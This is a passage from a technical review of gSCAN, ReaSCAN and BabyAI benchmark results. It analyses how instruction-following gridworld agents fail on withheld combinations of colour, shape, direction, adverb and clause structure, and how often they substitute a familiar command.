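| "big square" | 12 | 8.3% | 23.0% (32.2) |

The first row is the most informative. When the command contains "the red square", the baseline reaches that square about half as often as an agent choosing at random, and the small standard deviation means that all three networks did about equally badly. An agent that understood only one of the two words would do far better, scoring roughly 50% to 60%, because the distractor calculation for yellow squares also applies to red ones.

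A score below chance suggests that something draws the agent towards the other objects or away from the red square. It doesn't show whether the agent went to a red circle, a red cylinder, a blue square or a green square, which are all targets of familiar commands. It also doesn't rule out breakdown, although the 97.7% on the random split makes frequent breakdowns unlikely here.

One possible reason for the low score is that this split may encourage agents to avoid red squares. The commands that say only "the square" give this some support. They are familiar from training, and the scene contains just two objects, one of which isn't a square. An agent that applied the word "square" as it did in training should almost always succeed. Instead, the average is close to 50%, and the spread implies that at least one of the networks scored below 32%. These commands contain no unfamiliar phrase that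 could explain the failures, so the unfamiliar thing must be the red square itself.

These scenes can also mislead anyone measuring substitution. If the other object is a circle and the agent walks to it, the agent has correctly executed "walk to the circle", a familiar command that differs from the given one in a single word. But it may have understood the given command and avoided the red square. With only one wrong object available, an agent that navigates correctly can't fail in any other way, so the substitution rate would be 100% whatever the cause.

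Avoidance can't be the whole explanation, though. Given the average and standard deviation for "the small square", one network must have scored about 75% and the other two below 7%, so the successful network didn't avoid red squares in general. But on "the small red square", in scenes with the same number of objects, none of the three networks can have scored above about 29%, and on "the red square" none can have scored above 10%. Adding the correct colour to the command made the successful network much worse at finding the object.

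The baseline network can find and reach a small red square when the command leaves out the colour, but it usually does something else when the command includes "red". This is the strongest hint in the baseline's results that the agent substitutes familiar commands. In training, "red" described only circles and cylinders when it was applied to a target, so the word may pull the agent towards red circles and cylinders. The scores can't confirm this, because they would look the same if the word sent the agent to a blue square or left it choosing at random among the wrong objects.

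The attention results are less helpful for red squares than for yellow squares. In 47% of the red-square failures, the agent attended most to the correct target. Ruis and colleagues count red squares, too, as a failure to identify the target, because 47% is far below the 94% on the random split. But attention is an imperfect guide even on the random split. The agent succeeds in 97.7% of those episodes and attends most to the target in 94%, so in at least 3 or 4% it finds the object while attending most to something else.

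### Small circles

The relative-size split withholds circles of size 2 described as "small". At test time, such a circle is the smallest in the scene, and the agent must find it from a command like "walk to the small green circle". In the training data, "small" describes circles of sizes 1 and 3 and squares and cylinders of size 2, so only its pairing with circles of size 2 is new.

The scene for a command that names a "small green circle" contains two green circles of different sizes, so an agent that understood "green circle" but not "small" would choose correctly half the time. The baseline scored 53.0% on the commands that name the colour, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With GECA it scored 47.5%, with more variation between runs. Ruis and colleagues infer that the agent picks at random between the two circles of the right colour.

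On this reading, the agent is guessing between the two circles rather than substituting a familiar command. The substitution rate would also be high here, because every wrong choice between the circles carries out "walk to the big green circle". But an agent that treated "small" as "big" would almost never reach the right circle, and the baseline reaches it about half the time. It behaves as if the size word were missing from the command, even though it evidently can use that word on the random split.

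A fixed rule could also produce a 50% average. The other green circle has to be larger than size 2, so it is size 3 or 4. In training, size 3 circles were called "small" whenever the other circle was size 4, but size 4 circles never were. A network that had memorized which sizes count as small would go to the wrong circle whenever the other circle was size 3, and might go to the right one whenever it was size 4. If both sizes are equally common, the result would be 50% without any guessing. Splitting the score by the size of the other circle would show which explanation is right, but Ruis and colleagues don't report that breakdown.

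Commands that leave out the colour fit the guessing explanation less well. In the training data, about half of the commands for a given object name its colour. If the same is true of this test set, the overall score of 35.0% implies about 17% on commands such as "walk to the small circle". Choosing at random among all the circles in the scene would give about 24%. The gap is not large and the estimate is rough, but it slightly favours the memorized-size explanation, under which the agent would choose larger circles more often than chance. Across all failures on this split, the agent attended most to the correct target only 4% of the time, as both explanations predict.

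### Scenes that make every attribute necessary

Some of the baseline's successes on gSCAN may come from scenes where one word is enough to find the target. ReaSCAN's distractors largely remove this shortcut. Wu and colleagues trained an adapted version of the baseline on ReaSCAN three times, and Qiu and colleagues trained the original baseline on their spatial-relation commands.

| Test set | gSCAN | Spatial relations | ReaSCAN |
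|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 97.7% (0.2) | 86.5% (0.6) | 79.0% (1.2) |
| Yellow squares | 55.0% (39.4) | 5.5% (0.1) | 50.4% (4.0) |
| Red squares | 23.5% (21.8) | 40.1% (0.8) | 14.7% (0.6) |
| "Small" with a withheld shape or size | 35.0% (2.4) | not tested | 51.0% (3.7) |

(Exact match of the LSTM baseline, with standard deviations in brackets.)

The networks' scores are much closer together in the two later datasets. Wu and colleagues' three runs on yellow squares all scored fairly near 50%, whereas the gSCAN runs had been at least 68 points apart. The ReaSCAN scores of 50.4% and 51.0% suggest that the networks probably combine the attributes correctly some of the time. The network also makes errors for other reasons, since it scores only 79.0% on the random split. If it found the right clause as often as usual and then chose at random between two candidates, it would score nearer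 40%. The 51.0% is for commands containing "small cylinder", a phrase that never occurs in training, although "small" appears there with other shapes, including 22,866 examples with "small square".

Errors on ReaSCAN commands are also harder to interpret because the split withholds every command containing "yellow square", and the phrase can occur inside a relative clause, as in "the red circle that is in the same row as the yellow square". An agent that misread the phrase would look in the wrong row and might then choose the wrong red circle. Even with a full list of destinations, a researcher would have to distinguish this from an error about the target itself.

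Red squares are the hardest of the three ReaSCAN tests. They appear in the background of 266,164 training examples and are never the target in any of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the split is harder because the agent has to learn what a red square is from background objects. The gSCAN results point to a further possibility, which is that the agent has learned from those same examples that red squares are to be left alone. (Sikarwar and colleagues later found evidence of this in transformers.)

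The colours in effect swap roles in the spatial-relation dataset, where yellow squares are the harder test and are the objects that training never uses as targets. The red-square test also includes commands in which the red square is only the reference object, as in "a blue circle next to a red square", so the agent often has a familiar target to walk to. This probably explains most of the difference between 40.1% and 5.5%.

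Across the three datasets, the baseline scores 5% to 24% when the object was never a target in training (excluding the mixed red-square test) and 50% to 55% when the object was a target but the phrase is new. The colour itself doesn't seem to matter. The scenes and commands also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the apparent failure to combine two words is a learned habit of not going to a certain object.

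Each of the scenes behind the 5.5% score contains several yellow squares, and only the relation identifies the right one. An agent that understood "yellow square" and ignored the rest of the instruction would choose among them at random, and it could score as low as 5.5% only if there were about 18 of them. That many would hardly fit on a grid of 36 cells that also has to hold the reference objects. The network must usually have gone to something that wasn't a yellow square, or failed in some other way.

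### No count of the wrong objects

Ruis and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Sikarwar and colleagues do not report where the agent went each time it failed on the colour and size splits. Even Wu and colleagues, who chose their distractors to match particular misreadings, report only exact match. No published count of which wrong object the agent chose in these tests has been found elsewhere, though one may exist among the many papers on later gSCAN networks.

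Part of the reason may be that the errors soon became scarce. Qiu and colleagues' transformer scored at least 99% on all three gSCAN splits a year later, and researchers have more to gain from explaining a network that fails often. The baseline is still easy to study, because its code and data are public and it trains in less than 24 hours on a single GPU. A few days of computing would produce thousands of yellow-square and red-square failures to sort.

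*InstructMove* (2026), a robotics paper, tests robot policies on picking up a named object among similar ones. In one set of tasks, the policy π0.5 failed to reach the right object in 18 episodes. In most of these, the robot successfully lifted something else, and in 15 the object it lifted shared a conspicuous feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. For instance, when told to pick up a "yellow lemon", the robot approached a yellow lotion bottle.

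The tasks came from a split that the policy had seen, so they did not test withheld combinations. The count is also not compared with chance. The researchers deliberately filled the scenes with lookalikes, so a robot that picked a wrong object at random might often have lifted a lookalike too. Even so, the 18 episodes show that the robot usually grasped competently but chose the wrong object. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of the thousands of times an agent has failed to find a yellow square.

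## Errors in carrying out the action: direction, verb and manner

In the colour and size splits, agents usually failed by choosing the wrong object. In gSCAN's splits D, G and H, they mostly seem to have identified the right object but then either failed to reach it or handled it in the wrong way.

The correct outputs in these splits are new. For example, no training sequence shows an agent pulling something while spinning. By contrast, walking to a yellow square takes the same actions as walking to a blue square in the same cell, so a network that picks the right square can reuse a sequence it has produced many times. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, group D, G and H together because their correct outputs are new. They put F, which also concerns how the agent handles an object,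 with the colour and size splits.

| Split | Baseline | Transformer | Transformer ends in the target's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: Novel direction | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.0% (0.0) |
| F: Class inference | 92.5% (6.8) | 99.98% (0.01) | not reported |
| G: "Cautiously" from one example | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.0% (0.0) | 97.9% (4.5) |
| H: "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% (4.6) | 22.2% (0.01) | 88.2% (11.4) |

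(The first two columns of figures give exact match. Standard deviations are in brackets. The baseline is the LSTM network of Ruis and colleagues, and the transformer is that of Qiu and colleagues.)

### Targets to the south-west

In Split D, training excludes targets south-west of the agent. The agent has practised walking west, walking south, and turning a corner to reach targets in the north-west, north-east and south-east. The test only requires it to combine walking west with walking south. The baseline got no examples right in three runs.

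Qiu and colleagues show one failure of their transformer in full. The command is "walk to a blue square", and the square is one cell west and one cell south of the agent. The agent faces east, as every gSCAN agent does at the start.

| Symbol | Correct output | Where this leaves the agent | Transformer's output | Where this leaves the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn left | at the start, facing north | turn right | at the start, facing south |
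| 2 | turn left | at the start, facing west | walk | one cell south of the start |
| 3 | walk | one cell west of the start | (the sequence ends) | |
| 4 | turn left | same cell, facing south | | |
| 5 | walk | on the blue square | | |

The agent stops in the cell just east of the square, one turn and one step short of completing the task. Its output is the first half of another valid answer, which goes south before west: turn right, walk, turn right, walk.

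Ruis and colleagues describe the same pattern in the baseline, which usually walks all the way west or all the way south and then fails to turn. It ends in the target's row or column in 63.1% of the examples. The transformer does so in about 78% (the right row in 45.3% and the right column in 32.9%). A cell picked at random would share a row or column with the target only 31% of the time (11 of 36 cells), so the distance each network walks evidently depends on the target's position.

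The training sequences suggest why the agent doesn't turn. The demonstrations travel horizontally first, so a walk without an adverb begins with a right turn only when the target is due south, and no second turn follows. A walk that begins with two left turns goes west, then either ends there or turns right towards the north, so it never includes a third left turn. Ruis and colleagues likewise conclude that the network can't produce a sequence with three left turns, or two right turns, spread over the walk.

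*Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) tested this explanation by giving the agents random starting headings. An agent that faces west can reach a south-western target with "walk, turn left, walk", the same actions that take an east-facing agent to the north-east. The required sequence is then no longer new, but the baseline still scored only 0.28% and usually ended in the right row or column. The unfamiliar sequence of turns therefore can't be the whole problem. The network probably also needs practice in linking a target in that direction with the turns that lead there.

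*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* gives a different explanation, which is that the network generates every action from a static picture of the starting scene and so has to infer where each action has taken the agent. The paper's own network scored 0.16% on this split. In one failure, it correctly began with "turn left, turn left, walk" and then went wrong.

"Familiar route" seems a better description than "breakdown" for failures like the transformer's in the example. Its output would be correct if the blue square were due south of the agent. The agent has in effect replaced the target's position with a familiar one, while the words of the command stay the same. Under the definition used so far, however, the typical failure is a breakdown, because the agent normally stops in an empty cell.

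It is less clear how many cases are like this. An agent that ends in the right row may not have walked there in a straight line, and 37% of the baseline's attempts end in neither the right row nor the right column. A researcher could count the cases by moving the target in each failed scene to the cell due west of the agent in the target's original column, or due south in its original row, and checking whether the agent's output is the correct route to that cell. No published count of this kind has been found.

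This failure is hard to call goal misgeneralization, whether or not the agent takes a familiar route, because the agent seems to pursue the right target but lack the ability to reach it. Ruis and colleagues report that the baseline attends to the correct cell, and infer that it can identify where to go but not how to get there. Attention is an imperfect guide, as the red-square results showed, but here it agrees with the distance the agent walks.

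Setzler and colleagues found a related shortfall on split I, where the correct sequences are longer than any in training. The baseline produces an exact match in only 2.1% of the examples, but its output has the right overall structure (such as walk, turn, walk, pull) in 72% and takes the agent in the right direction in 80%. In most cases the output just has too few actions, for example two steps before a turn instead of three.

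### Pulling while spinning

Split H withholds every command that contains both "pull" and "while spinning", although each occurs in more than 66,000 training examples. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, explain that "while spinning" requires the agent to make four left turns before each move and before any turn towards a new direction. The four turns bring the agent back to its original heading.

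Suppose the command is "pull the red circle while spinning". The agent stands against the western wall, facing east, and the circle is two cells ahead. The circle is light, so one pull moves it one cell, and nothing blocks its path to the wall. The table compares the correct output with two that leave out some or all of the spinning.

| Step | Correct output | No spinning | No spinning during the pulls |
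|---|---|---|---|
| Move one cell east | turn left ×4, walk | walk | turn left ×4, walk |
| Move one cell east | turn left ×4, walk | walk | turn left ×4, walk |
| Pull the circle one cell west | turn left ×4, pull | pull | pull |
| Pull the circle one cell west | turn left ×4, pull | pull | pull |
| Symbols in total | 20 | 4 | 12 |

The last two columns are illustrations, since no paper lists a typical wrong output for this split. Qiu and colleagues do show one failure, in which the transformer finds the right object but omits some required actions. Both illustrations also omit required actions. The new element in the correct output is four left turns followed by a pull. In training, four left turns can come before a walk or a push, but never before a pull.

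These sequences are also long, which leaves more room for error. According to Spilsbury and colleagues, the correct output averages 43 symbols in this split, compared with 13 in the random split. But length alone can't explain a score of 22.7%. If the baseline made errors on each symbol independently and at the same rate as on the random split, it would still get about 93% of these sequences right.

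The scores are also suspiciously similar. The transformer averages 22.16%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Setzler and colleagues' network, which receives an updated scene after every action, scored 21.94%, or 21.95% with random starting headings. Another transformer, trained by Spilsbury and colleagues, scored 22%. Sporadic errors would be unlikely to produce such close scores, so the networks all seem to succeed on much the same fifth of the test examples.

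The examples that the networks get right may be those in which another object blocks the target, so the agent can't pull it. The correct output is then the same as for "walk to the red circle while spinning", a familiar command. Blocked targets should be fairly common, because any command with a size word comes with a scene of twelve objects. If this guess is right, most of these networks fail on nearly every example that requires both spinning and pulling. Splitting the scores by the number of pulls required would test the guess.

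The network in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* did better than 22%, averaging 33.6% over six runs, but with a standard deviation of 20.8 points.

More varied language doesn't help much. When Ruis and Lake added 150 invented adverbs to the training set, the baseline architecture, enlarged to handle the extra data, scored 25.3%. Spilsbury and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase all the gSCAN commands, which raised the vocabulary from 18 words to 859, and their transformer scored 19%.

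### Learning "cautiously" from a few examples

Split G also concerns an adverb, but it doesn't test recombination in the same sense, because "cautiously" is rare by design. In the main version of the split, the word appears in one of 367,933 training examples.

The baseline is trained on this example about 109 times, once in each pass through the training set, always with the same scene and the same answer. There is therefore little evidence about which actions are due to "cautiously" and which to the rest of the command. The rule is also hard to guess. As Ruis and Lake explain, a cautious agent turns towards its new direction, looks both ways (left, right, right, left) and then moves, whereas a spinning agent spins before it turns. If the one example is a straight walk, it doesn't show whether the agent should look before or after turning.

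The baseline scores 0% after one example, 0.5% after five, 2.0% after ten and 4.6% after fifty. These low scores show that the network learns a new word slowly. They provide little evidence about whether it could combine "cautiously" with a new verb if it had learned the word properly, which is the ability split H tests with "while spinning".

### Where the agent ends up

To find out whether failures on splits D, G and H come from choosing the wrong object, Qiu and colleagues compared the agent's final position with the target's. On G, the transformer ends in the right cell in 97.9% of examples, although its exact match is zero. On H, it does so in 88.2%, against an exact match of 22.2%. If all the successes on H end in the right cell, about 85% of the failures do too.

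An agent that ignored the adverb would produce much the same figures. It would substitute the familiar command, walking to the circle and pulling it in the ordinary way, as in the table's "no spinning" column. One would also expect a network to ignore "cautiously" when it has had almost no reason to learn a response to the word.

However, the agent would also reach the same final position if it carried out "pull the red circle hesitantly", "push the red circle while spinning" or "walk to the red circle while spinning". These commands are also familiar, but following one of them would be a different error from ignoring the adverb. An agent that spins on the way and then pulls without spinning also reaches the right cell, but its output matches no gSCAN command, so it would be a breakdown on the strict definition.

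Qiu and colleagues also don't explain how their calculation treats correct pulls that move the agent away from the target's original cell. The safest reading is that the agent usually walks to the right object, but it's unclear what it does with the object afterwards.

The share of failures in which the output exactly matches the adverb-free sequence would settle whether the agent falls back on the command without its adverb. This share is the substitution rate with that command as the only neighbour counted. Based on the position figures, the share can be at most about 85% on split H and 98% on split G for the transformer, but even a much lower value would be informative.

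Neither Ruis and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues report this share, and no published figure has been found elsewhere. The share would be easy to compute from a network's saved outputs, because the public gSCAN code can generate the correct sequence for any command and scene.

The baseline doesn't seem to ignore the adverb every time. Ruis and colleagues break down its scores by the length of the correct sequence, for split H and for split G with fifty examples, and on both splits exact match falls as the sequences get longer. An agent that always ignored the adverb would score zero at every length, so after fifty examples the baseline must sometimes apply "cautiously" correctly, at least when the sequence is short. The pattern on split H is weaker evidence, because blocked targets need no pulls and therefore have shorter sequences.

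If the share turned out to be high, the network would more likely be processing the unfamiliar pairing as if the adverb were missing than dropping the adverb because commands without one are more frequent. In the gSCAN grammar, having no adverb is one option alongside the four adverbs, so "pull the red circle" shouldn't be much more common in training than "pull the red circle hesitantly".

Qiu and colleagues see a link with SCAN, which has no scenes and where networks had difficulty with "jump twice". Adverbs such as "while spinning" mean the same thing in every scene, so the difficulty on these splits may be the same one and may have little to do with grounding.

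### Pushing a heavy square

Split F also withholds a pairing, pushing squares of size 3, but the baseline scores 92.5% on it, close to the 96.6% it achieves on "push" commands in the random split. The agent could infer that these squares need two pushes per cell from having pulled them or from having pushed other objects of that size.

Even some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to weight. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* shows a case in which the baseline attends to the correct square but keeps pushing after a green cylinder has blocked its path.

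Ruis and colleagues conclude that the agent correctly places the square in the class of heavy objects. The result is consistent with this conclusion, but it could also have a simpler explanation. Pushing a heavy square takes exactly the same actions as pushing a heavy circle from the same cell, so the correct output is already familiar. Shape also has no effect on weight in gSCAN, so once the agent has reached the object, a network that uses only the object's size will always push the right number of times.

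Falling back on the nearest familiar case therefore gives the right answer on split F but the wrong one on split H, where the nearest case is either pulling without spinning or pushing while spinning. Based on their experiments with added adverbs, Ruis and Lake suspect that networks generalize to new adverbs by something like nearest-neighbour reasoning, treating a new case like the most similar one seen in training. That would explain both the high score on F and the low score on H.

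F would be a more demanding test if the benchmark were changed slightly so that squares of size 3 were heavy but circles and cylinders of that size were light. The network's 32,738 examples of pushing those circles and cylinders would then suggest the wrong answer. Only the 7,656 examples of pulling the square would show that it needs two pushes per cell.

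## Errors in reading sentence structure, and commands that training leaves ambiguous

An agent can understand "yellow square" without grammar, because the two words pick out the same object in either order, but to follow ReaSCAN's relative clauses it has to work out which object each clause describes. Four ReaSCAN splits test new combinations of these clauses and the objects in them. On one of these splits, researchers have measured fairly directly how often an agent carries out a familiar command instead of the one it received.

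### How relative clauses pick out a target

A ReaSCAN command can add one or two conditions to the object it names. "That is" introduces the first condition and "and" introduces the second, as in this invented example:

> walk to the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as the green circle

Suppose the scene contains these objects, counting rows from the top and columns from the left:

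| Object | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 2 | 3 |
| First blue cylinder | 4 | 3 |
| Second blue cylinder | 6 | 5 |
| Red square A | 4 | 6 |
| Red square B | 6 | 3 |
| Red square C | 5 | 3 |

Square A shares a row with the first cylinder but has no green circle in its column. Square C shares a column with the green circle but has no cylinder in its row. Only square B meets both conditions. An agent that used only the first condition couldn't choose between A and B, and one that used only the second couldn't choose between B and C.

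The training commands have no conditions, one or two. Wu and colleagues built four splits that go beyond them:

- B1 mentions two objects that never occur in the same training command, such as a small red circle and a big blue square. The relations in these commands are a familiar pairing.
- B2 combines the relations "same size as" and "inside of", which never occur together in training.
- C1 adds a third condition, introduced by a second "and".
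- C2 replaces the "and" with another "that is", so that one clause is nested inside the other.

They tested the LSTM baseline and the network that represents the scene as a graph of objects.

| Split | Test examples | LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,753 | 79.0% (1.2) | 99.0% (0.6) |
| B1: New pair of objects | 10,002 | 52.2% (1.6) | 69.7% (0.3) |
| B2: New pair of relations | 6,660 | 39.4% (1.5) | 52.8% (2.8) |
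| C1: Third condition | 8,375 | 49.7% (2.7) | 57.0% (8.0) |
| C2: Nested clause | 8,003 | 25.7% (1.4) | 22.1% (2.7) |

(Exact match, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.)

The B1 result is surprising because "small red circle" means the same thing whatever other object the command mentions. The graph network makes almost no errors on the random split but gets 30% of these commands wrong. It has apparently learned something about particular pairs of objects that leads to these errors.

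B2 is a less clean test of recombination. "Inside of" is common in training and occurs with "same row as" in 58,863 examples, but "same size as" is much rarer because the generator discards many commands containing it as unnatural. Every B2 command also involves a box, and ReaSCAN incorrectly encodes any object in a box's top left corner. When Sikarwar and colleagues corrected this encoding, their transformer's score on B2 rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, so some of the errors on this split are unrelated to the new pair of relations.

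For C1, Wu and colleagues suggest that LSTM-based networks may perform poorly on sequences longer than those in training. A network might, for example, drop the third condition, which leaves a familiar two-condition command. If the distractors work as intended, that shorter command fits at least two objects, and a network that chose between two at random would be right half the time. The scores of 49.7% and 57.0% are compatible with this error, but many other mixtures of errors would also produce them.

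C2 has the lowest scores. Wu and colleagues describe both networks' results as "catastrophic failures", and suspect that the graph network builds relations into its object representations in a way that doesn't suit new relations. The scores alone could equally suggest guessing, since an agent that picked at random among four red squares would score 25%.

### A nested clause read as a familiar one

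Changing a single connective turns the example into a C2 command:

> walk to the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder that is in the same column as the green circle

The last clause now describes the cylinder. The cylinder in the green circle's column is the one in row 4, so the target is square A, the red square in that row. An agent that treats the second "that is" as "and" will apply the last clause to the square, as in the original command, and go to square B.

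Sikarwar and colleagues ran their rewriting test on this split, changing the second "that is" to "and" in every command. The transformer gave the same answer to both versions 93% of the time, and 99% of its answers to the altered commands were correct.

Together, these figures give a lower limit for the substitution rate. At least 92% of the answers to the original commands must have been correct executions of the altered ones, which leaves at most 8% that were anything else. The transformer's exact match on C2 was 27.3%, so it failed on 72.7% of the examples. Even if all of the remaining 8% were failures, the share of failures in which it correctly executed the familiar command would be

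$$S\ \ge\ \frac{72.7-8}{72.7}\approx 0.89$$

(This assumes the network in the comparison scored 27.3%, the average over three runs.) If the agent had chosen uniformly among ten wrong objects, for example, it would have gone to this one in only 10% of its failures. No comparable figure has been found for any other gridworld split, so this is the clearest measured case in these benchmarks of an agent substituting a familiar command.

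If at least 92% of the transformer's answers are correct under the familiar reading and 27.3% are correct under the nested one, at least 19% of the examples must have the same answer under both. This can happen when, for instance, a second green circle stands in the target's own column. Most of the transformer's correct answers therefore don't show that it understood the nesting either. The LSTM, the graph network and an earlier transformer all score between 22% and 26% on C2, perhaps because they too succeed mainly on examples where the misreading gives the right answer.

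### Why training could not settle the meaning of "that is"

Sikarwar and colleagues call the split "unfair" because, they argue, nothing in the training set distinguishes "that is" from "and". They therefore don't blame the transformer for this misreading.

Their argument is easiest to follow with made-up words in place of some of the English. They replace "that is" with "tafyo" and "and" with "axyo". In the first command above, one condition would begin "tafyo in the same row" and the other "axyo in the same column". A learner has to work out from the demonstrations which object each word attaches its condition to.

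The demonstrations show that "axyo" applies its condition to the first object in the command, even though another object comes in between. They leave "tafyo" ambiguous. It might apply its condition to the nearest preceding object, as "that is" does in English, or to the first object, as "axyo" does. In every training command, "tafyo" comes directly after the first object, so the first object is also the nearest and both rules give the right answer. The rules first give different answers in the C2 test.

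Sikarwar and colleagues also made the opposite change, replacing every "and" with "that is" in the other six compositional splits. On average, 93.5% of the transformer's answers stayed the same, though some commands probably contained no "and" to replace, which would raise the average. Every B2 command has two relations and therefore an "and", yet 95.3% of the B2 answers stayed the same. On C1 only 72.8% did, so the transformer does not treat the two connectives as fully interchangeable when there are three conditions.

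If the argument is right, a network should learn to handle nesting once its training data show what "that is" means. Sikarwar and colleagues tested this by training models on 100,000 examples from the original training set and 6,000 from C2. These commands contain up to two clauses nested in a chain. They then tested the models on 4,500 new examples with chains of three, such as a square located by a cylinder, which is located by a circle, which is located by another object. The best model got 85.6% of them right.

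Examples making up under 6% of the new training set were enough for the transformer to interpret most commands with deeper nesting than any in its training set. The original failure therefore probably didn't come from an inability to handle nested clauses. The transformer still failed on 14.4% of the new test, and these errors remain unexplained. Some may again be substitutions, with the third clause attached to the wrong object, but Sikarwar and colleagues don't break them down.

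They suspect that C1 has a similar flaw but could not identify it. A later result counts somewhat against this. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Syntax-Guided Transformers*, ran each command through an off-the-shelf parser, a program that works out which words depend on which, and let each word attend only to the words connected to it in the parse. Together with sharing weights across all encoder layers, this raised the score on C1 from 75.9% to 92.6%, though neither change improved it alone. The original demonstrations were evidently enough for C1 once the network also had the grammatical structure.

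On C2, the same network scored 21.8% with the two changes and 25.0% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Kamali and Kordjamshidi repeat the explanation that the training data lack the necessary information. A correct parse would link the last clause to the second object, but no training command required the network to use such a link.

### When substitution is a failure to follow the instruction

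These results limit what a high substitution rate can show. An agent that executes a familiar command in place of the given one has failed to follow the instruction only if its training determined what the instruction meant. Otherwise, it has chosen one of several meanings consistent with its training, and the researchers intended a different one.

"Determined" needs a careful definition. Let $D$ be the training set, in which each example consists of a command $c$, a scene $s$ and the correct actions $a$. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of rules under consideration for turning commands and scenes into actions. The rules that training leaves open are

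$$V=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ h(c,s)=a\ \text{ for every }(c,s,a)\in D\}$$

Training determines the meaning of a new command if all the rules in $V$ produce the same behavior for it. If $\mathcal H$ contains every conceivable rule, training never determines the meaning of a withheld command, because some rule fits all the demonstrations but produces absurd behavior for the new combination. Every failure on every compositional split would then be excusable.

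The unfairness argument therefore depends on which rules count as reasonable. In C2, the rival rule attaches every clause to the first object, which makes it at least as simple as the intended rule. But a learner with a different structure might favour nesting from the start. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) presents a system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and reports that it finds targets more accurately than earlier purely neural methods across the B and C splits.

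The yellow-square split is much fairer by this standard. The intended rule is to find the object that matches both the colour and the shape in the command. A rule that sends the agent to the blue square instead would need "yellow" to mean yellow for circles and cylinders but blue for squares. That rule also fits the demonstrations, but nothing in them suggests it, and it is more complicated than the intended one.

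Ruis and colleagues' hypothesis, that the network learns that colour words never refer to yellow squares, has more support in the data. But that rule only excludes yellow squares as targets, whereas the misreading in C2 picks out a specific target. If an agent regularly responded to "yellow square" by walking to the blue one, ambiguous training data would be a weak explanation.

Red squares are harder to judge because they appear in training only as background objects, so the training data does support a rule of avoiding them. Sikarwar and colleagues found that their transformer did better on this split when they kept red squares out of the background, which suggests that it had learned such a rule.

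The demonstrations are compatible with the avoidance rule but never require it. Exactly one object fits each training command, so the words already exclude any red square in the background, and an agent that simply followed them would make no errors. At test time, the rule conflicts with a command whose words are individually familiar. Failing to approach "the red square" therefore looks more like a failure to follow the instruction than the C2 errors do, although the researchers' choice of training scenes encouraged it.

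One objection to excusing the C2 errors is that an English speaker who had studied the ReaSCAN training set would correctly read a command with a second "that is". Sikarwar and colleagues accept that the meanings of these commands are "apparent to humans", so they substitute nonsense words in their explanation.

But English speakers have met nested clauses many times, whereas these networks start with no knowledge of English. In a fairer comparison, people would learn "tafyo" and "axyo" from the demonstrations alone and then face the C2 commands. No such experiment with ReaSCAN has been found. Some people might well attach "tafyo" to the nearest object because their own language works that way, while others might copy the pattern of "axyo". If the made-up words stood for "yellow" and "square" instead, nearly everyone would probably find the yellow square.

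The objection is stronger if a split is meant to test whether a network shares human expectations about language. C2 is then a legitimate test, and these networks fail it. Even so, the low scores would reflect different assumptions more than a lack of ability, and results on the repaired test suggest that extra examples can correct those assumptions.

If someone asks for square A and the agent goes confidently to square B, it hardly matters to them whether training determined the command's meaning. The training of Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting agent was similarly ambiguous, because it never separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. Such ambiguity can therefore still lead to goal misgeneralization, but the first thing to repair is the training data.

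## BabyAI and agents that act step by step

Unlike most gSCAN networks, a BabyAI agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it can recover from an error. If its mission is to pick up the yellow ball and it picks up a blue one instead, it can drop the blue ball, fetch the yellow one and still finish in time. The episode then counts as a success, even though the agent carried out a familiar mission first. In gSCAN, the same detour would score zero on exact match.

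An agent can also succeed without using the command. If a room contains six objects and the agent has time to visit three of them in random order, it will reach the target in half of its episodes. A success rate of 50% could come from an agent that ignores its instructions, one that interprets them correctly half the time, or one that always identifies the target but often runs out of time.

Some successes in published BabyAI results do include such detours. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues found that agents trained only on a planner's demonstrations took more than twice as many steps as the planner when they succeeded, even on familiar missions. They also repeated the test under a strict rule that ended the episode in failure if the agent picked up a distractor. The success rate of agents trained without feedback fell to between 65% and 70% of its previous value. Since the rule affects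 only episodes in which the agent picks up a wrong object, about a third of the original successes must have included such a pickup.

### Filtering the generated missions

The original BabyAI platform has no setting for keeping a combination out of training. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) worked around this by generating many missions and keeping only the suitable ones. This takes little computation when only one combination matters. Leaving doors aside, BabyAI has 18 combinations of colour and object type, so a uniform generator would make a yellow box the goal in about one mission in 18. But if a mission involves two objects and the researcher needs a particular combination for each, only about one in 324 will be suitable.

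The 2023 study withheld the yellow box as a goal. In missions to put one object next to another, it also withheld the blue ball as the object that stays in place. Three other tests changed the agent's starting position, the size of the room, or the location named in the mission. The study used four single-room levels and four mazes, with 128 test seeds for familiar conditions and 128 for changed ones.

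The agents learned from recorded episodes without exploring. A random policy produced the recordings, so many show failures. The network, a Decision Transformer, predicts the next action from the episode so far. Depending on the version, it also received the mission, the reward still to be earned, or feedback in words. "Task feedback" marked the completion of part of the mission, and "rule feedback" gave the reason when an action, such as walking into a wall, had no effect.

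The score is the share of sub-goals completed. "Put a yellow ball next to the green box" has four sub-goals, so an agent that reaches the yellow ball and does nothing else gets 25%. The study plots these scores in charts, and its tables list the differences from an agent that received only the mission:

| What the agent received | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and both kinds of feedback | +4.28 | +2.41 |
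| Mission and rule feedback | +5.62 | +2.12 |
| Mission and task feedback | −1.34 | −2.15 |
| Feedback without the mission | +4.96 | +4.96 |

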